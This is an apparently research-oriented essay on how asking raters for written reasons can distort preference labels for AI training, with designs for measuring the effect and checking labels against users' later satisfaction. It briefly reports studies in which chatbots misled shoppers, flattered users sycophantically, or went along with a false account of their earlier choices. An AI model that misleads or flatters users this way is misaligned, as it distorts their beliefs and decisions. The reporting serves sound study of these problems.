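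Raters in a labeling project with ranked criteria know what the reviewer wants. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory studies kept participants from knowing which methods their evaluators approved of. They suspect that this explains some of the good results, and that people in organizations with well-defined standards may just follow them, even when the standards are poor. *Do the Right Thing* similarly reports that in a simulated meeting, accountability did not always lead advertising agency staff to emphasize the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to favor whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

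For a dataset like HelpSteer2, then, the anticipation effect should mostly push choices towards the guidelines. This improves the data only if the guidelines describe the target preference.

The wording of the request may also matter. Patil and colleagues describe how one or two words can turn a friendly question into a demand, as when "help us to understand" becomes "justify". They add that researchers do not yet fully understand how such changes affect decisions. A team comparing ways to collect rationales should therefore word the request the same way in each.

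### Making the request harder to anticipate

The simplest way to keep raters from anticipating the request for reasons is to surprise them. Raters label 20 pairs with no mention of reasons, and the software then asks them to explain the last label. The request doesn't influence any of the 20 labels, but the surprise works only once per rater, so collecting 1,000 rationales takes 1,000 raters. Raters who have worked on similar projects may expect the request, and others may read about it on a forum. The instructions can truthfully say that the session ends with some follow-up questions.

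Another drawback of surprise is that raters won't read more carefully because of a question they don't know is coming. If a rationale requirement improves labels by making raters check facts, hiding the requirement removes that improvement along with any distortion.

Alternatively, the software can request reasons for a random share of pairs, say 10%, and decide whether to ask only after the rater has locked the label. If a plain label takes two minutes and writing reasons adds two more, the average time per label is 2.2 minutes instead of 4. Raters would know only that they might have to explain a given choice. In the best case, the anticipation effect shrinks in proportion to the share of pairs, so a 10-point effect falls to 1 point. It may shrink much less, since the attraction effect grew among Simonson's students even though his warning was only moderately convincing.

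To measure how expecting to be asked for reasons affects choices, the team has to give different raters different request rates, such as 0%, 10% and 100%, and tell them the rate. Comparing pairs that were followed by a request with pairs that weren't can't measure this effect, because raters made both sets of choices under the same expectation.

Because requests are random, the team can also compare choices on the next pair after a request with choices on the next pair after no request, without collecting more data. If raters choose the warmer response 58% of the time after a pair without a request and 55% after a pair with one, answering the request lowered the rate on the next pair by 3 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from habit, and some from the reminder that requests happen.

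The remaining option is to collect every label first and ask for reasons in a later session. If raters know about the second session from the start, they still label expecting to explain their choices. If they don't know, one surprise request can cover many pairs per rater. But some raters won't return, and those who do must reread every pair. They may also have changed their minds by then, so the form should let them say they would no longer give the same label instead of making them defend it.

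Asking at the end of the same session avoids most of these problems. A rater could label 20 pairs and then, without warning, be asked to explain a random five of them. The team would have 20 labels unaffected by the request for reasons, and five rationales, before the rater had time to forget much or drop out. For the next batch, the team would need new raters or would have to accept that returning raters expect to be asked for reasons.

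These comparisons rest on reasoning about the designs. The accountability experiments didn't test surprise requests, random requests or later sessions on preference labels.

### Separating expectation from writing

A team can measure how much expecting to give reasons affects raters' choices by randomizing the warning and the request separately. Every rater labels a block of ten pairs. At the start, the team tells half of the raters that they will have to explain their choices after the block, and tells the others nothing about reasons. After the block, the team asks half of the raters in each group to write their reasons. It then tells everyone that it won't ask for reasons again, and all raters label ten more pairs. The table gives invented shares of raters choosing the warmer response.

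| Group | First ten pairs | Next ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, no request | 62% | 62% |
| No warning, request | 62% | 59% |
| Warning, no request | 57% | 61% |
| Warning, request | 57% | 58% |

Nobody writes anything during the first ten pairs, so comparing warned with unwarned raters there isolates the effect of anticipation, here −5 points. The request comes after these pairs and can't have affected their labels, so any difference between the two unwarned groups in this block would come from chance or a software fault.

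In the next ten pairs, raters who had been asked for reasons choose the warmer response 3 points less often than raters who had not, both among those who were warned and among those who were not. Because each comparison holds the warning constant, this difference isolates the effect of having written reasons on later choices. Raters who were only warned still choose the warmer response 1 point less often than raters who were neither warned nor asked. They may have kept looking for features they could explain, or they may not have believed that the requests were over.

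Warning raters that they will have to explain their choices, then never asking them to, is a small deception. The team could instead truthfully tell the warned raters that they have an even chance of being asked, but this would measure the effect of a possible request, which may be smaller than the effect of a certain one.

Each main comparison uses all the raters, so the study needs fewer of them. Under the assumptions used earlier, with ten labels per rater in each block, detecting a change from 60% to 64% would take about 670 raters in total. The comparison between raters who received only the warning and raters who received neither uses half as many raters and could not detect a 1-point difference.

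To measure how much recording the choice first helps, the team also needs one group that writes reasons before every choice and another that writes them just after. Suppose these groups choose the warmer response 50% and 54% of the time, compared with 62% in the group that gives no reasons. Recording the choice first would then have removed 4 points of a 12-point effect. The remaining 8 points would match the 5 from expecting to give reasons plus the 3 from having written them for earlier choices.

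### Do the reasons explain the choice?

Locking the label protects it but may make the rationale less informative. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had to justify a position they had already taken wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts. When the audience's views were unknown, complexity averaged 1.39 for people who wrote after stating their attitude and 2.05 for those who wrote before. People with no audience wrote equally complex thoughts in either order, so commitment alone doesn't explain the difference. Raters who write for a reviewer after choosing have both a commitment and an audience. Their rationales will probably leave out whatever was good about the rejected response, unless they are asked to include it.

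Rationales written after the choice can also be wrong about why the rater chose. The most direct evidence for AI responses is Wu's choice-blindness experiment, which had people justify responses they had rejected. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs from a public preference dataset and justified ten of their choices, with just one response on the page. Only four of the ten showed the rejected response, so participants couldn't tell from a request for reasons that the responses had been swapped.

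Participants explicitly reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants detected none of their four swaps. One participant chose a response that explained why people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

That example is not typical. Only 42 justifications (21%) described something found in the swapped response, which the participant had rejected. Another 69 (34.5%) described the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Another 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

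Language models did the sorting and Wu checked the results by hand. The published breakdown covers only the swapped pairs. It would help to know how often the same procedure matches an ordinary justification to the wrong response, since two answers to the same question often have strengths in common.

The 91% figure also depends on a strict rule that a swap counted as reported only if the participant said the page showed the wrong response. Criticizing the response did not count. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards had not reported any at the time. Wu also cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues that measured people's pupils during choice-blindness trials, and takes it to suggest that some people who report nothing have still noticed at some level.

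Wu argues that this distinction makes no difference to a training pipeline, because a person who notices and stays silent leaves the same label as one who never notices. That is true of the label, but the distinction matters for the rationale. A participant who suspects a glitch and writes something polite to get to the next page is not sincerely misremembering their preference, and better instructions could reduce such responses.

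### What the swaps say about ordinary labels

The swaps show that a plausible rationale is weak evidence that the label is right. They do not show that 91% of preference labels, or any other particular share, are unreliable, because the participants made their choices normally and the software recorded them correctly. The mismatch arose when the experimenter then showed them the wrong text.

Wu also found that participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two people can disagree because their tastes differ, so the low agreement doesn't prove that either set of labels is wrong.

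An accidental click closely resembles a swap. If a rater means to pick A but clicks B, the next page presents B as their choice and asks for a justification. The rater may not notice the mistake, since Wu's participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the swaps. A few raters may do better with both responses on screen, as Wu notes is common on professional platforms. The form could also ask "You chose B. Is that right?" before it asks why. A reviewer could look for rationales that describe the other response, as more than a third of the justifications for swapped responses did.

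Wu lists the required justification as a limitation because it could have made people look harder and notice more swaps, or pressured them to write something regardless. Showing only one response on the justification page probably also made the swaps harder to notice. We therefore don't know how often raters would miss a real misclick.

### Letting raters change the label

Writing a rationale sometimes reveals a mistake. For example, a rater starts to explain that response A's advice was sound, rereads it, and sees that the filing deadline is wrong. If the rater can't correct the label, an error they have just found stays in the data. But if the corrected label replaces the original, writing reasons can again affect the recorded choice.

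The solution is to record the rater's preference both before and after they write a rationale. The software locks the first label, then asks separately which response the rater prefers once the rationale is written. Suppose 620 of 1,000 first labels favor the warmer response. After writing, raters switch away from it in 50 cases and towards it in 10, so its share falls from 62% to 58%.

Some of those raters would have changed their minds just from looking again, without writing anything. To measure this, a comparison group should reread the pair for about as long and get the same chance to revise, but not write reasons. If 25 raters in this group switch away from the warmer response and 15 switch towards it, the warmer response's share falls by one point, to 61%. Writing reasons would then account for 3 of the 4 points lost in the group that wrote them.

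This figure will probably be smaller than the full rationale effect. Tetlock and colleagues found that people defend positions they have committed to, and a first label is a commitment. Wu cites experiments in which people who were led to believe they had preferred a certain face favored it in later choices. Someone who has just argued for A may like it more, which would make a switch to B less likely.

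Raters may also avoid revising because they fear looking inconsistent or because it takes another click. The form should require an answer to the second question whether or not the preference has changed, and the instructions should state that nobody will lose pay for switching. But raters who know they will get a second chance may take less care over their first choice.

Which label to train on depends on the target preference. The first label is the natural choice for immediate liking, while the revised label is probably better for considered judgment. Before assuming that revised labels are more accurate, the team should check them on pairs with known errors.

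### Having a model write the rationale

A team that wants rationales only as training material can have a language model explain the existing labels instead of asking raters, as Just and colleagues did. This takes none of the raters' time, and it causes no anticipation effect if they never expect to give reasons. Even models with no more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, wrote useful rationales.

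Their method treats the label and the rationale as two separate steps:

P(label and rationale) = P(label) × P(rationale, given the label)

They train the language model on both parts, by minimizing

−log σ(d) − γ log P(rationale, given the label)

where d is the model's own margin in favor of the preferred response, and γ sets how much the rationale counts. The term for the label is the same as it would be without rationales.

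Training on the rationales can still change what the model learns, because they emphasize some merits over others. Just and colleagues observed that when rationales mentioned conciseness, the trained model wrote much shorter responses. Similarly, if a model writes the rationales and explains every label in terms of accuracy, the model trained on them could learn to favor accuracy, even where raters chose a response for its warmth. The rationales would then bring back the emphasis on easily named features, although the labels hadn't changed.

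Model-written rationales also can't confirm that a label is right, because the instructions tell the model which response to defend. Another of Wu's experiments suggests how readily models defend a choice they are given. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six went along with the claim in 4% to 33% of trials. When the model's earlier answer contained only a label and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 went along in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, though six models still objected almost every time. A model that adds rationales to an existing dataset also has only a label to work from, and it isn't asked to object.

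A team can test its rationales by reversing a random sample of labels, having the model explain them, and asking reviewers to identify which explanations were written for reversed labels. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the rationales don't help them find bad labels.

Even a convincing model-written rationale is a guess about why a person chose. The model has no information about whether the rater skimmed the second paragraph or disliked the opening sentence. Asking the rater to approve the model's explanation wouldn't fix this, since many of Wu's participants accepted a false account of which response they had chosen. The dataset should record who or what wrote each rationale. Otherwise, anyone who later uses the rationales to study what raters noticed could mistake the model's guesses for the raters' own reasons.

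## Looking for signs of distortion in datasets already collected

Preference datasets with rationales usually lack labels for the same pairs from comparable raters who weren't asked for reasons, and the original raters are no longer available for follow-up. The existing labels may still contain hints of a rationale effect, but other causes can produce the same patterns.

### How the HelpSteer projects collected reasons

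It helps to know whether raters, when they made a choice, expected to have to explain it. In HelpSteer2 they almost certainly did, because they had to justify each verdict and the examples in their guidelines came with written explanations. Wang and colleagues found that about 85% of the justifications gave the verdict in the first sentence. That doesn't show that raters chose before thinking of reasons, because a rater can think through the reasons first and still start the justification with the verdict.

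HelpSteer3 required more writing. Its guidelines, which Wang and colleagues published with the data, asked for 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response was, plus the 10 to 50 words on the preference itself, for a total of 110 to 550 words per pair. The task overview lists the ranking before any of this writing, but the detailed instructions cover the helpfulness justifications before the ranking, so the order on screen is unclear. Neither paper's description of the procedure mentions locking the label before raters wrote.

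Other rules could have influenced the labels. Raters had to keep their ranking consistent with their helpfulness scores. They also had to avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that" in their justifications, which would have made it hard for a rater to say that they simply found one response kinder.

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both kept only the three closest labels for each pair. HelpSteer2 dropped 10% of the pairs because those labels spanned more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3, and another 22% because the labels' average rounded to zero. HelpSteer3 also dropped any pair that at least one rater marked as having no valid response.

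These filters can hide how closely raters were split. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor response A. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records B as clearly "better", although two of the five raters preferred A. Those two raters' reasons are also missing, because even the fuller of HelpSteer2's two sets of justifications has at most three per pair. Asking for reasons can most easily change the winner in close pairs, so anyone looking for this effect needs the unfiltered labels.

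### Comparing one dataset with another

The simplest check is to compare a dataset that has rationales with one that doesn't. HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, contains over 160,000 pairs and no published justifications. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 3 models trained on it scored no higher than 60% on a difficult set of chat comparisons, while one trained on HelpSteer2's ratings scored above 80%. The gap may not be due to HelpSteer2's written reasons, because HH-RLHF also used weaker models to generate its responses and had fewer controls on label quality.

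Differences in prompts alone can create an apparent rationale effect or hide a real one. Suppose raters who aren't asked for rationales choose the warmer response 70% of the time for personal prompts and 40% for factual ones. The table compares one dataset without rationales to two possible datasets with them.

| Dataset | Personal prompts | Warmer response wins, personal | Warmer response wins, factual | Overall |
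|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Rationales, no effect | 20% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Rationales, 10-point effect | 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% |

In the second row, the warmer response appears to have lost 9 points, but only because the dataset has fewer personal prompts. In the third row, requiring reasons made it lose 10 points on every kind of prompt, but the extra personal prompts hide nearly all of the loss.

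Comparing personal prompts only with personal prompts would fix this, but it wouldn't remove differences between raters. If the second dataset's raters were engineers who choose warm responses 10 points less often under any form, the shares would also be 60% and 30%, even if asking for reasons had no effect.

Prompt selection can exclude specific kinds of requests. HelpSteer3's raters had to flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would never have labeled the tenant's question about the deposit. A dataset that leaves out many of the situations in which people want sympathy may seem to show that raters don't value sympathy.

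### Before and after a change of form

A project that started requiring reasons partway through provides a better comparison, especially if it kept the same raters and drew its pairs from the same source. A sudden shift in the labels on the day of the change would suggest that the requirement affected them.

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 don't offer a clean comparison of this kind, because they differ in more than the length of their justifications. The average justification of a preference fell from 483 characters in HelpSteer2 to 215 in HelpSteer3. HelpSteer2's labels were concentrated near a tie, whereas most parts of HelpSteer3 had peaks at a clear preference for one response or the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to the company that supplied the raters and the difficulty of the prompts, which came from two collections of ChatGPT conversations.

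| Data | Supplier of raters | Source of prompts | Labels concentrated near |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | A tie |
| HelpSteer3, general and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | A clear preference |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | A clear preference |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | A tie |

Neither explanation fits all four rows by itself. Scale AI supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, but it has the same pattern as the data from Translated. The code prompts came from ShareGPT but produced clear preferences. The two causes may have worked together, or the new guidelines may have mattered, since they tied the strength of a preference to the gap in helpfulness scores. Shorter justifications may also have contributed, but the published labels aren't enough to isolate their effect.

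Even a single project may change several things at once. If the text box appears on a new screen, for example, the layout has changed too, and layout alone shifted the labels that Kern and colleagues collected.

Labels can also jump when the form stays the same. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators read uses of antithesis from research papers and marked the ones they found annoying. In one set of items, one annotator marked 5.6% of the first batch and 10.0% of the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the form had started requiring rationales between the two batches, the increase would have looked like an effect of that change.

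A team that plans to change its form can switch groups of raters to the new form on different dates. If each group's labels shift when its own form changes, an unrelated event is less likely to be the cause.

### A rater's first labels

If raters gradually learn to choose what they can explain, they should pick the warmer response less and less often over their first few dozen pairs, and then the rate should level off. An analyst can look for this pattern in any dataset that records who gave each label and in what order.

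Raters change with practice whether or not they give reasons. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that labeling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and all three annotators gave longer runs of the same label. The gain in speed didn't correspond to label quality. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites research in which annotators agreed less with their own earlier labels over time.

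If raters have read guidelines that mention justifications, even their first labels may be distorted, because they could already be expecting to give reasons. Comparing early labels with later ones is more useful when a similar group labels without giving reasons. If preference for the warmer response falls by 8 points over the first 50 pairs in the group that gives reasons and by 6 points in the other group, ordinary practice probably accounts for most of the decline.

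### Labels and the features that rationales name

Another possible sign of distortion is that labels depend only on the features raters write about. An analyst can check this by estimating feature weights as in a randomized comparison, but with only one set of labels.

A weight near zero on warmth could mean that raters chose what they could explain, that the guidelines never mention warmth, or that the two responses in each pair were about equally warm. If the labels favor a feature that raters never write about, the rationales are incomplete, but requiring them may still have reduced that feature's weight.

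Counting the features that rationales name is difficult. In the HelpSteer3 paper, 67.7% of HelpSteer2's justifications contain a word related to correctness, compared with 49.4% of HelpSteer3's. Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to length, since HelpSteer2's justifications are more than twice as long. Their earlier paper, using the same list of words, reported only 12.9% for HelpSteer2.

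In HelpSteer2, preferences also have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the two responses' helpfulness scores. The same raters gave both, one after the other, so the correlation may partly reflect their wish to be consistent.

In the PRISM dataset, by contrast, participants scored model responses during a conversation and answered questions about their choice after the conversation ended (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They rated how much each of several attributes had mattered in preferring the top-rated first response to the others. They had also rated the importance of similar attributes in an initial survey. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses these answers to compare what 1,396 participants said they wanted with what they rewarded in 29,347 responses.

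PRISM didn't require participants to give reasons before scoring. If their scores closely fit the attributes they later named, this would show that such a fit can arise without requiring reasons, though the opening survey may have drawn attention to those attributes. Participants also held about five conversations each on average, so after the first one they could expect to be asked about attributes.

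### Reasons that raters volunteer

Some datasets include reasons for only some of their labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a five-language dataset in which annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One could compare the explained choices with the others, but what this would show depends on who decided which choices to explain.

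The comparison would be an experiment if the software had asked for reasons at random, before the choice, but it can be badly misleading if raters decide for themselves whether to explain. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the two responses to the tenant, and 620 choose the warmer one. Explanations are optional, and 30% of those who chose the warmer response give one, compared with 60% of those who chose the more factual response, because a wrong deadline is easy to point out. Among the explained choices, the more factual response then leads by 228 to 186.

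The warmer response therefore wins 45% of the explained choices and 74% of the unexplained ones. Everyone chose before deciding whether to write anything, so no label changed, even though the 29-point gap looks like a negative rationale effect. Comparing only choices on the same prompt doesn't remove the gap, since this example has only one prompt. Comparing each rater's explained and unexplained choices wouldn't remove it either if the same rater is more willing to explain some choices than others.

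### Inconsistent scores in PRISM

A dataset's makers can also check whether people give similar scores when they see similar material again. Ghafouri and colleagues, who classify labels by whether they reflect a real preference, ran this check on PRISM. They used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs with nearly the same meaning, then compared each person's scores within a pair. In 136 of the similar pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, and the average gap in those 136 was 34 points.

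The inconsistent pairs came from 103 people, or 26.6% of the annotators counted. These percentages imply about 680 similar pairs from about 390 people, so the check left out most of PRISM's 1,500 participants. The prompts were similar, but the responses could differ, so a person might reasonably score a better answer higher. Only 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and response from the same model. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the models were told to stay under 50 words, so the figures may not carry over to longer answers.

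A large change in scores doesn't always change the preference label. A rater in a generous mood may score both responses 20 points higher and still prefer the same one.

The result shows that many scores are unstable, but not that asking for reasons changed them, because PRISM didn't compare people who had to give reasons with people who didn't. If ten people raise their scores the second time and ten others lower theirs by the same amount, all twenty are inconsistent but the average stays the same.

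Repeated items are still worth including because they show how much labels change when the form stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5% of items would provide some of this information at modest cost.

Removing inconsistent raters is riskier. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter could also create a false difference between datasets with and without rationales, just as an attention check can between the arms of an experiment.

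### Relabeling a few hundred pairs

A team can separate the effect of requiring reasons from differences in raters and prompts by collecting new labels. The team draws 150 pairs at random from a dataset with rationales and 150 from one without, before any filtering for agreement. It then recruits raters from one pool and randomly assigns them to label the 300 pairs with or without giving reasons. The table uses invented numbers to show how often raters chose the warmer response.

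| Labels | Pairs from the dataset without rationales | Pairs from the dataset with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 43% |
| New, no reasons | 55% | 50% |
| New, reasons required | 51% | 46% |

The original datasets differ by 12 points. When the new raters give no reasons, the two sets of pairs still differ by 5 points, so that part comes from the prompts and responses. Requiring reasons lowers the share by another 4 points on the pairs from the dataset with rationales, from 50% to 46%. The remaining 3 points, between 46% and the original 43%, must come from chance or from some other difference, such as the raters, their training or the date.

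Under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, three labels per pair in each arm would reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. Collecting them would take 90 hours and cost $1,350 at $15 an hour. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 15 labels per pair in each arm and cost $6,750. That is still cheap compared with relabeling a whole dataset, and the new labels for pairs from the dataset with rationales could also serve as a calibration sample for correcting the rest of that dataset.

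## Checking labels against users' later satisfaction

If a team wants its labels to record later satisfaction, it can ask users who have had time to act on a response. A tenant who rates an answer on the spot has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the answer influences that guess. Suppose response A says the tenant has 60 days to file a claim for a deposit, when the law allows 30. The tenant would later rate the answer 9 out of 10 if they got the deposit back and 3 if they didn't. After reading A, the tenant thinks the chance of success is 80%, so a reasonable rating on the spot is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. If the real chance is 20%, later ratings from such tenants will average 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. *RLHS* makes the same argument about training in general, that immediate feedback depends on beliefs the response may have distorted.

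Asking raters to predict which response will help more in the long run doesn't solve this. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six responses by which one the person asking for advice would most want right now, and by which was most likely to help in the longer run. The paper notes that the long-run ranking is a judgment made at the time of the study, not an observed outcome. A rater who believes the wrong deadline will overrate A in both rankings.

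Users' later ratings are a useful check on labels only for some target preferences. They are irrelevant if the target is immediate liking. If the target is considered judgment, they help only when users find out what was wrong with a response.

Even when the target is later satisfaction, the team has to specify whether it means the average rating or the share of users who would be happier with a response. Suppose 70% of tenants already know the deadline and would later rate A at 8 and B at 7, while the other 30% don't know it and would rate A at 2 and B at 8. B has the higher average, 7.3 against 6.2, which agrees with the choice of most raters who gave reasons. But 70% of tenants would be happier with A, which is closer to the result without reasons, where 62% of raters chose A. A test that gives each user one response can estimate the two averages, but it can't estimate the share of users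 who would be happier with A, because no user rates both responses.

### Testing the pairs that divide the arms

The team needs later ratings only for pairs on which the two arms disagree. If raters in both arms prefer A, learning whether A satisfied users doesn't show which arm's labels are better.

For each disagreement pair, the team shows a user one of the two responses at random. After a set delay, it asks how satisfied the user is with the response, from 1 to 10. It then calculates

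D = average rating of responses that won with reasons − average rating of responses that won without

If D is positive, requiring reasons moved the winners on these pairs towards what satisfies users later, and if D is negative, it moved them away. The software has to choose at random which response to show, because if it showed the warmer response to users who sounded upset, the two groups would have different problems as well as different answers.

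Users of a live service can't wait while raters label a pair, so the team can show a response first and label the pair afterwards. The software generates two responses, stores both and shows the user one at random. Raters in each arm later label the pair without knowing which response the user saw. The team then needs labels only for pairs whose users answered the follow-up. But many of those pairs won't be disagreement pairs, so the team has to survey more users.

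### How many users and how many labels?

Suppose the team has 800 disagreement pairs with one user each, so that 400 users see each arm's winner. Ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. With the usual 5% test and 80% power, the smallest difference the team can reliably detect is

2.8 × 2 × √(2 / 400) ≈ 0.4 points

If only 60% of users answer, each group has 240 ratings and the figure rises to about 0.5.

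This calculation assumes that all 800 pairs are real disagreements. Suppose instead that the team starts with 1,600 candidate pairs. In half of them, A's share falls from 62% to 38% when raters give reasons, and in the other half it is 62% in both arms. The majorities will differ in about 800 pairs whether the team collects three or fifteen labels per arm, but the number of labels affects how many of those disagreements are real and how many are due to chance.

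| Labels per arm | Real disagreement pairs among the 800 | Measured D if the true gap is 1 point | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450 | 0.35 | $7,200 |
| 7 | 498 | 0.50 | $16,800 |
| 15 | 576 | 0.66 | $36,000 |

The costs use the same hourly pay and labeling times as the earlier examples. D shrinks because, in a chance disagreement, the majority of raters who give reasons is equally likely to favor either response, so these pairs contribute nothing on average. With three labels per arm, both majorities are also reversed in 84 of the 450 real disagreement pairs, and the test would miss a true gap of one point about 30% of the time even if all 800 users answered.

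The team can also compensate for fewer labels by adding users. With three labels per arm, it would need about 2,800 users to match the statistical power of 800 users with fifteen labels per arm. At $2 per follow-up, labels and follow-ups together would cost $12,800 instead of $37,600. This works only if several people can receive the same response, such as when the team recruits many tenants with the same problem.

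### Studies that compare immediate and later ratings

Several studies suggest that people's immediate reactions to AI systems can be a poor guide to their later ones. None of the studies varied whether people had to give reasons, so they can't show whether labels collected with or without reasons would better predict later satisfaction.

The largest divergence comes from the human experiment in *RLHS*, in which 200 people shopped for products with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products' features only from the chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model had played the customer in both chatbots' training. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether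 the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one led people to much worse purchases. But the "later" rating came in the same session, after the researchers had told buyers the one fact that mattered. Someone who buys a television at home may never check its resolution. The experiment therefore shows how far ratings can move when users learn the truth, but it doesn't measure how far they would move after a week of ordinary use.

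In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to ask eight people to rate their real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini over two weeks. The extension asked them to rate a conversation again when they opened an email that seemed related to it, on average 44 hours later. They rated 71 of 182 conversations twice. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

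The evidence for a general decline is weaker than those counts suggest. Ratings of clarity fell in all 29 cases where they changed, but the published p-value is 0.068, which the researchers' test would give if only four people's average ratings had changed. The researchers probably compared each person's averages, in which case a few participants account for the result. They also tested five kinds of rating, and the result for trust would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Homework made up 69% of the conversations.

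*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger randomized trial, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, by 0.09, on the researchers' combined well-being scale. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 and indistinguishable from zero. A team that measured only the immediate effect would have concluded that the advice made people feel worse than chatting about hobbies did. However, the trial measured well-being, which depends on much more than one response.

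The follow-up's questions also matter, because asking only about the chatbot can miss effects on other parts of users' lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics with one of three chatbots or to a group that used none. People whose chatbot affirmed their views found the conversations more helpful than people with a neutral chatbot did, and felt better after them. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. This measure was exploratory, and the researchers found no difference in time spent with other people.

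Users may also remain satisfied with a response that misled them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs up more often than average. The rate was below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false.

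These ratings are not a before-and-after comparison. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response. But the pattern shows why a later rating isn't enough to measure considered judgment, because someone who still believes a false claim a month later has no reason to rate the response lower.

### Users who don't answer

Missing answers can reverse the result even if the same share of users answers in both groups. Suppose half of the users who received A would rate it 8 and the other half would rate it 4, for an average of 6, while everyone who received B would rate it 6.5. If 80% of A's satisfied users answer but only 40% of its dissatisfied users do, A's observed average is about 6.7. Overall, 60% of A's users answer, the same share as B's. A appears to win by about 0.2 points, but it would lose by 0.5 if everyone answered.

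Increasing the response rate limits the damage from dropout. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the follow-up, and kept about 95% of participants. Keeping participants is harder over longer delays. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI (37.1%) completed a second survey about a year after the first. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results accordingly, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about the people who left.

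In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of the people assigned to a chatbot dropped out before completing all 12 sessions. The researchers assumed that their data on these people accounted for any relevant difference between them and the people who stayed. That assumption fails if users leave because of something the researchers never recorded, such as a bad outcome after the last survey. A team running the disagreement-pair test can pay a random sample of nonrespondents much more to answer one question, then check whether their ratings differ from those of the original respondents.

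### Luck, hindsight and self-defense

Events unrelated to the chatbot's answer can affect a user's later satisfaction. For example, a landlord may return the deposit because a relative told him to. Serving answers at random balances these events between the two groups on average, so they don't bias D, but they do make ratings more variable. If the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.5 points, the smallest detectable difference with 800 answers rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

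Hindsight is harder to deal with because it may affect the two responses differently. Suppose B includes an estimate that the tenant's claim has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the tenant loses. The estimate may have been right, but the tenant can still blame B. A offered sympathy but no prediction, so the tenant has less to blame it for. The team can ask users how good the response was given what anyone could have known at the time, although people may struggle to set the outcome aside. If the team only wants to measure how satisfied users feel, it should leave the effect of blame in the ratings.

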